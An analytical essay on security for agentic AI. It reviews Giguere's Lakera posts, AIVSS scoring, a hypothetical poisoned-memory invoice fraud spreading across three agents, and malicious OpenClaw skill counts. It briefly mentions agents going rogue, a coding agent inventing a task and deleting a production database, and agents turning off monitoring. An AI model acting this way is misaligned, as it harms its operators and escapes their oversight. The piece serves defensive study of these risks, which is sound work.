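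Least privilege protects against many such cases, because a limit on access applies whether the request came from an attacker, a misunderstanding or the agent's own planning. For example, an agent without write access to the monitoring system cannot switch it off. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends running agents in environments where they cannot alter logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

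The rule helps less when the agent's job is to maintain the monitoring, because the task then requires the access. Separation of duties works better in that case. The agent can propose a change to the monitoring, and a person or an independent system can decide whether to apply it.

### Scoring the effect of autonomy

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Giguere argues in his AIVSS post on the Lakera blog that CVSS misses what happens when an agent can act on a flaw. He recommends AIVSS as a way to ask "how much worse" the flaw then becomes, and gives this formula:

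AIVSS = ((CVSS base score + agentic score) / 2) × threat multiplier

The agentic score is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool use, memory and contact with other agents. An assessor gives each factor 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The threat multiplier reflects whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

With a multiplier of 1, a moderate flaw with a CVSS score of 5 in a highly autonomous agent with an agentic score of 8 gets (5 + 8) / 2, or 6.5. A severe flaw with a CVSS score of 9 in a more limited agent with an agentic score of 4 gets (9 + 4) / 2, which is also 6.5. The formula raises the moderate flaw's score by 1.5 points and lowers the severe flaw's by 2.5. Averaging lowers the score whenever the agentic score is below the CVSS score, so the calculated increase in severity can be negative.

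OWASP chose the average to give the flaw and the agent around it equal weight. More autonomy raises the result by half a point for each fully present factor, but the result is no longer a CVSS score with something added for autonomy, which is what Giguere's explanation suggests. OWASP's own example of tool misuse falls from 9.4 to 8.7, or from "critical" to "high", even though the agent has an agentic score of 8.5.

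The multiplier contributes to that fall. In this version it runs from 0.91 for a flaw with no known exploit to 1.0 for one under active attack, so it can lower the average but not raise it. Giguere says it "dials the score up" when attackers are using an exploit, which is true only in comparison with the same flaw's score before the attacks began.

OWASP has since replaced the formula. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the new version on 19 March 2026, and it was still current in mid-2026, according to the security company Spektion. Version 0.8 starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10:

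AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The multiplier is now 0.50 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 1.00 if attackers are using it. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. With both set to 1, the two cases come out as follows:

| Case | CVSS | Sum of agentic factors | Averaging formula | Version 0.8 |
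|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate flaw, highly autonomous agent | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Severe flaw, more limited agent | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 9.4 |

The new formula fits Giguere's question much better than the one he published. Autonomy can no longer lower a score, and only safeguards can bring it below the CVSS figure. OWASP describes the 0.67 for strong safeguards as a provisional value that the project's members agreed on, so it doesn't measure how well safeguards work.

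Version 0.8 also shows roughly how much narrow permissions lower an agent's score. Suppose the agent with the moderate flaw has the maximum points for autonomy, tools and changing identity. If the company restricts its tools, lets it act alone only on minor matters and gives it one fixed identity, the factor sum drops from 8 to 6 and the score from 9.0 to 8.0. That seems a small reduction for changes that would stop most of the harms in the invoice case. The formula weights all ten factors equally, so the agent keeps its points for features such as unpredictability and long-term memory.

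Equal weights produce an odd result in one of OWASP's examples, in which an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant has no relevant external tools and scores 0 for that factor, but its total rises from 2.1 under CVSS to 7.1, or "high", under AIVSS. On Giguere's argument, an assistant that cannot act should be among the less dangerous. OWASP advises assessors to look at the individual factors as well as the total. The entries for tools, autonomy and identity are the most informative for decisions about permissions.

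## How a compromise spreads, and the case for security before wide deployment

Narrow permissions limit what one agent can do with a false account number, but the number can still reach other agents, which may repeat it and act on it using their own permissions.

Giguere's third phase, "Allow the System to Propagate", covers how a compromise spreads. In the February 2026 post on the Lakera blog, he points out that agents often trust messages from inside their own system. A bad instruction can pass between agents as routine work, whereas an intruder in an ordinary network usually has to break into each new machine. Agents also load tools while they run, so one altered entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that consults it without a software update.

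### One false record, three agents

Suppose the company splits its invoice work between three agents, a planner, an executor and a reviewer, which all read the same supplier memory. An attacker has planted a false account number for the printing firm in that memory and marked it "verified".

The planner retrieves the note and writes a step to pay 1,200 euros to this account. The executor trusts the planner and submits the payment. The reviewer checks that the firm is an approved supplier, that the amount matches the purchase order and that the account matches the supplier memory. The payment passes because the false account number came from that same memory. The software then records that the company paid the firm at this account and that the reviewer approved the payment.

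The next week the planner retrieves two records of the account, and the newer one has an approval attached. Giguere describes this feedback in his fourth phase, "Lose Containment," in which oversight agents register an action as compliant with policy, memory stores the result, and later plans use it as fact. Deleting the planted note no longer helps much, since the payment history now supports the false number. If the printing firm asks where its money is, an agent that answers suppliers could consult that history and reply that the company has paid.

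A reviewer that looked up the account in the signed contract would have caught the error in the first week.

Research on ordinary mistakes supports this part of the account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which Barrak measured failures in a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Agents that run on the same model are also likely to share its blind spots.

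*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 runs that ended in a wrong answer or none. The median error passed through five recorded hops before it became visible, commonly because one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the runs by Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, evidence against the error was available but went unused. Every run in the sample failed, so these figures show how uncorrected errors spread but not how often agents correct their errors.

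Some measurements of spread are also too high. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored an experiment with three travel-planning agents. The automated judge had counted warnings about another agent's wrong airport as repetitions of the error, because such warnings have to mention the airport.

### OpenClaw, and the difference between MCP and skills

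Giguere's main example of an agent ecosystem is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. Brauchler (2026) explains in *Securing Agentic AI* that OpenClaw can run code, schedule jobs, create sub-agents and rewrite the files that define its own role. A sub-agent that reads hostile text can pass a poisoned answer back to the agent in charge. Brauchler works for NCC Group, which sells security testing.

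In the OpenClaw post on the Lakera blog, Giguere distinguishes MCP, which governs how agents reach tools, from skills, which contain instructions for what agents should do. In the invoice case, MCP would connect the assistant to a payment function with fields for a payee and an amount. A skill for processing invoices would contain instructions to read the mailbox, match each invoice to a purchase order and run a script included with the skill if the match failed. Giguere thinks skills are the greater danger because people rank, share and install this packaged behaviour, usually without reading it.

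An experiment in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives him some support. An agent followed the documentation of 39 real skills in a sandbox and ran 144 commands, only two of which appeared word for word in that documentation. About a third of the commands had a kind of effect that none of the documented code had. At least with this agent, even someone who read a skill carefully could not have predicted much of what the agent would do.

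But the distinction is less firm than Giguere makes it. In his November 2025 post on the Lakera blog, he warns about hidden commands in tool descriptions, and an MCP server can use these to teach an agent bad behaviour too. The distinction works best for agents like OpenClaw. The software developer Willison (2026) comments that full terminal agents such as OpenClaw have almost no reason to use MCP. They can run commands directly, so a hostile skill may have access to the whole machine.

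Giguere offers security chiefs five reasons to worry:

1. Agents constantly read untrusted text, which makes them easy to deceive.
2. They "have hands", so a deception can have real effects.
3. Users install popular skills and follow the instructions without auditing them.
4. Adoption outruns procurement, risk review and monitoring.
5. People who set up their own agents may isolate them badly, grant them too many credentials or expose them to the internet.

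Deception and real effects are dangers with any agent. Unaudited installation is a concern more specific to skills, and researchers have counted how often it goes wrong.

### Counts of malicious skills

ClawHub is the main public catalogue of OpenClaw skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a publisher needed only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers imitated the names of popular skills, inflated their own ratings and distributed programs that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

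*ASTELD* (2026) reports the best-known count, which was done by the company Koi Security. Three research papers, *ClawdPwned*, *MalSkills* (2026) and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), used other samples. Giguere's colleague Mathys published Lakera's count in *The Agent Skill Ecosystem*.

| Source | Sample | Method | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, in *ASTELD* | 2,857 on ClawHub | Company audit | 341 (11.9%) |
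| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 for OpenClaw | Audit against OWASP's list for language models | 49 "likely malicious" (1.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | Automated scan, then manual review of 620 flagged skills | 400 (0.27%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Automated pipeline, then confirmation | 157 (0.16%) |
| Mathys | 4,310, of which 221 examined in detail | Company audit | 44 linked to ClawHavoc |

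The highest rate is about 75 times the lowest. Koi audited a single registry in the middle of an attack, while the two largest samples are much broader. The definitions and the treatment of copies also differ. *Technical Report* (2026), which manually confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counted a skill again each time someone republished it under a new name. The 1,184 skills in a later ClawHavoc total came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. These numbers reflect how easily an attacker could publish skills more than a user's chance of installing malware.

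A scanner can also flag harmless skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 33 of the harmless ones. If those rates held in a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, it would flag about 91 malicious skills and 5,445 harmless ones, and a security team would soon stop reading the alerts.

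Most of the attacks were also fairly old-fashioned. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious ClawHub skills and classed most of them as conventional supply-chain abuse in a new setting. It found that 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *SoK* (2026) reports instead that 91% of malicious skills contained prompt injection. The two papers may be counting some of the same behaviour, because an instruction to install a fake prerequisite can deceive a human reader but also works as a prompt injection if an agent reads it.

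The counts confirm Giguere's warning that skills can distribute malware, but they don't establish his further claim that unsafe behaviour packaged this way spreads "faster than traditional malware ever could". Mathys links the 44 skills to more than 12,559 downloads, but ClawHavoc's operators inflated download counts, and a download does not prove an infection.

### What researchers saw on Moltbook

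Moltbook is a social site on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) dates its launch to January 2026, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. Giguere describes agents that copy one another's methods, develop private shorthand and start to probe each other's limits, though his post gives no measurements of this behaviour. He calls the site "the rehearsal" and compares agent ecosystems to *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's novel in which schoolboys on an island without adults turn on one another.

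Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, which produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. Social engineering made up 31.9% of attacks and prompt injection only 3.7%. Adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones, but a reply to an adversarial post doesn't mean the agent obeyed it.

The agents engaged with each other less than Giguere suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that agents quickly produced forms of governance and religion, but only 4.1% of interaction was reciprocal and 88.8% of comments were shallow. These findings give little support to the idea that the agents were learning from each other and forming a culture.

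The analogy to Golding's island, which has no adults, also understates how much people were involved in Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the site's agents were not fully autonomous, because their owners wrote the files that shaped what they said. Some people bypassed the site's checks and ran spam and prompt-injection campaigns themselves. Giguere's practical point still holds, because a site full of agents gives a human attacker a large audience, but it is more about attackers than about agents left to themselves.

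### Whether the OWASP list describes a sequence

Giguere writes that the risks on the OWASP agentic list "are not independent categories" but "describe a progression." However, his four phases leave out three of the risks (unexpected code execution, exploitation of human trust and rogue agents), which he names only in his tables.

Code execution would fit easily into the second phase, where he mentions that a model's false output can become executed code. The other two are harder to place, because an agent can mislead a person at any stage and can go rogue without an attacker.

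Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe OWASP's list as a response to incidents and treat each risk separately, not as a step in a sequence. *Agentic Security*, a January 2026 slide deck by Sotiropoulos, sorts the risks by type of deployment. A single assistant inside a vendor's product mainly faces goal hijack, memory poisoning and exploitation of trust, while cascading failures become a main concern once a company connects several agents.

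The examples in those slides and in Giguere's own table show that a failure can begin in any phase:

| Giguere's phase | OWASP risks he places there | A case that can begin there |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise intent | Goal hijack, memory poisoning | A hidden line in an email redirects an assistant |
| Convert autonomy into power | Tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse | A powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent during a handover, before any attacker arrives |
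| Enable propagation | Insecure communication between agents, supply chain | A backdoored MCP server copies a company's emails to an attacker |
| Lose containment | Cascading failures | A security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network |
| None | Code execution, human trust, rogue agents | A coding agent invents a maintenance task and deletes a production database |

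The backdoored mail server is the clearest difficulty for Giguere's argument, because the example comes from his own summary. The agent sends a legitimate email, as intended. The leak requires no change to the agent's goal and no second agent, so a company that watched only for altered goals would miss it.

Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* quotes OWASP's statement that the cascading failures category concerns how faults spread "rather than their origin". That fits Giguere's view of cascades as a late stage, though the earlier stage may be an honest mistake. In his AIVSS post on the Lakera blog, Giguere defines a cascade as a single mistake that spreads across connected systems.

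Giguere's phases are best read as one common path through the list of ten risks. They are useful because they lead readers to consider how far a bad decision could spread, which a plain list doesn't do. However, there is less public evidence for the later phases. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident or exploit for six of the ten risks, but not for insecure communication between agents or cascading failures. Giguere says that Lakera already sees cascades in its testing and in its customers' systems, but he doesn't describe one.

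### The argument about timing

The case for acting early rests on three premises in Giguere's posts.

**Adoption is outpacing governance.** Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* reports a survey from the last quarter of 2025 in which 50% of organizations were piloting agentic AI and 24% had it in production. The shares are probably higher by now. The evidence about governance is weaker. Forrester repeats one start-up's story of a Fortune 500 customer that discovered more than 600 agents it hadn't known about. Keren Katz, who co-leads OWASP's agentic list, likewise said in OWASP's December 2025 release that companies often don't realize they are running agents. The premise is plausible, though its main sources sell security products.

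**Unsafe behaviour can spread by installation.** ClawHavoc is good evidence of this. Registries have since added checks, and ClawHub listings now carry results from three scanners, according to *After the Party* (2026). But *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already screened their listings.

**Containment gets harder as more workflows trust an agent's output.** Giguere says it gets "exponentially harder", but whether the growth is exponential depends on how a company connects its agents. If a false record feeds three workflows, and each of these writes a record that feeds three more, the error reaches 39 workflows in three rounds (3 + 9 + 27). If twelve workflows read the record and write nothing back, the error stops at those twelve. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) also finds that spread depends on the system's layout and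 on where the error enters.

A reader can infer from these premises that security should come before wide deployment, but Giguere doesn't say so outright in any of his six signed posts. He comes closest in the November 2025 post, where he writes of early MCP: "Agents were becoming powerful before we'd fully understood how to keep them safe." He ends the OpenClaw post by saying open agent ecosystems are not inherently bad but need guardrails. In his conference report, *OWASP Global AppSec DC 2025*, he takes deployment as given and relays the question everyone there was asking: "How do we secure what we have already built?"

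The premises support a modest version of the conclusion, that a company should limit an agent before connecting it to many others. Making the reviewer consult the contract on the first day takes less work than tracing a false account number through a year of payment records. Defenders of a general delay in deployment would also have to show that testers can find the important faults in advance, and that waiting does less harm than it prevents.

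Some faults seem to show up only when a system is in use. OWASP built its list largely from incidents and exploits in working systems, and Brauchler advises caution with OpenClaw but considers its failures valuable demonstrations for the security industry. But a system doesn't have to be widely deployed to reveal such faults. The researchers who ran the 144 commands watched an agent in a sandbox and learned how it departs from its instructions.

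Waiting for complete security could also take a very long time. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Models have become much more resistant to planted instructions, but none of the recent test results guarantees security. Meanwhile, a company that waits keeps paying employees to do the work, and people make mistakes too.

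Safeguards have drawbacks even when they cause no delay. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they can make agents less usable and add friction for users. In Brauchler's example, the main agent finds urgent emails safely by handing each one to a sub-agent that has no tools and may answer only "true" or "false". Ordinary code checks that the answer is one of the two. A hostile email can then at most get itself marked as urgent, but the main agent can no longer summarize the email or draft a reply, which is much of what people want from an assistant.

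The invoice company could start with tight limits and relax them later. It might begin with one agent, a few established suppliers and a payments service that looks up every account itself. After checking several months of payments against the bank's records, it could connect the agent that answers suppliers' emails, but keep that agent from writing to the supplier memory.
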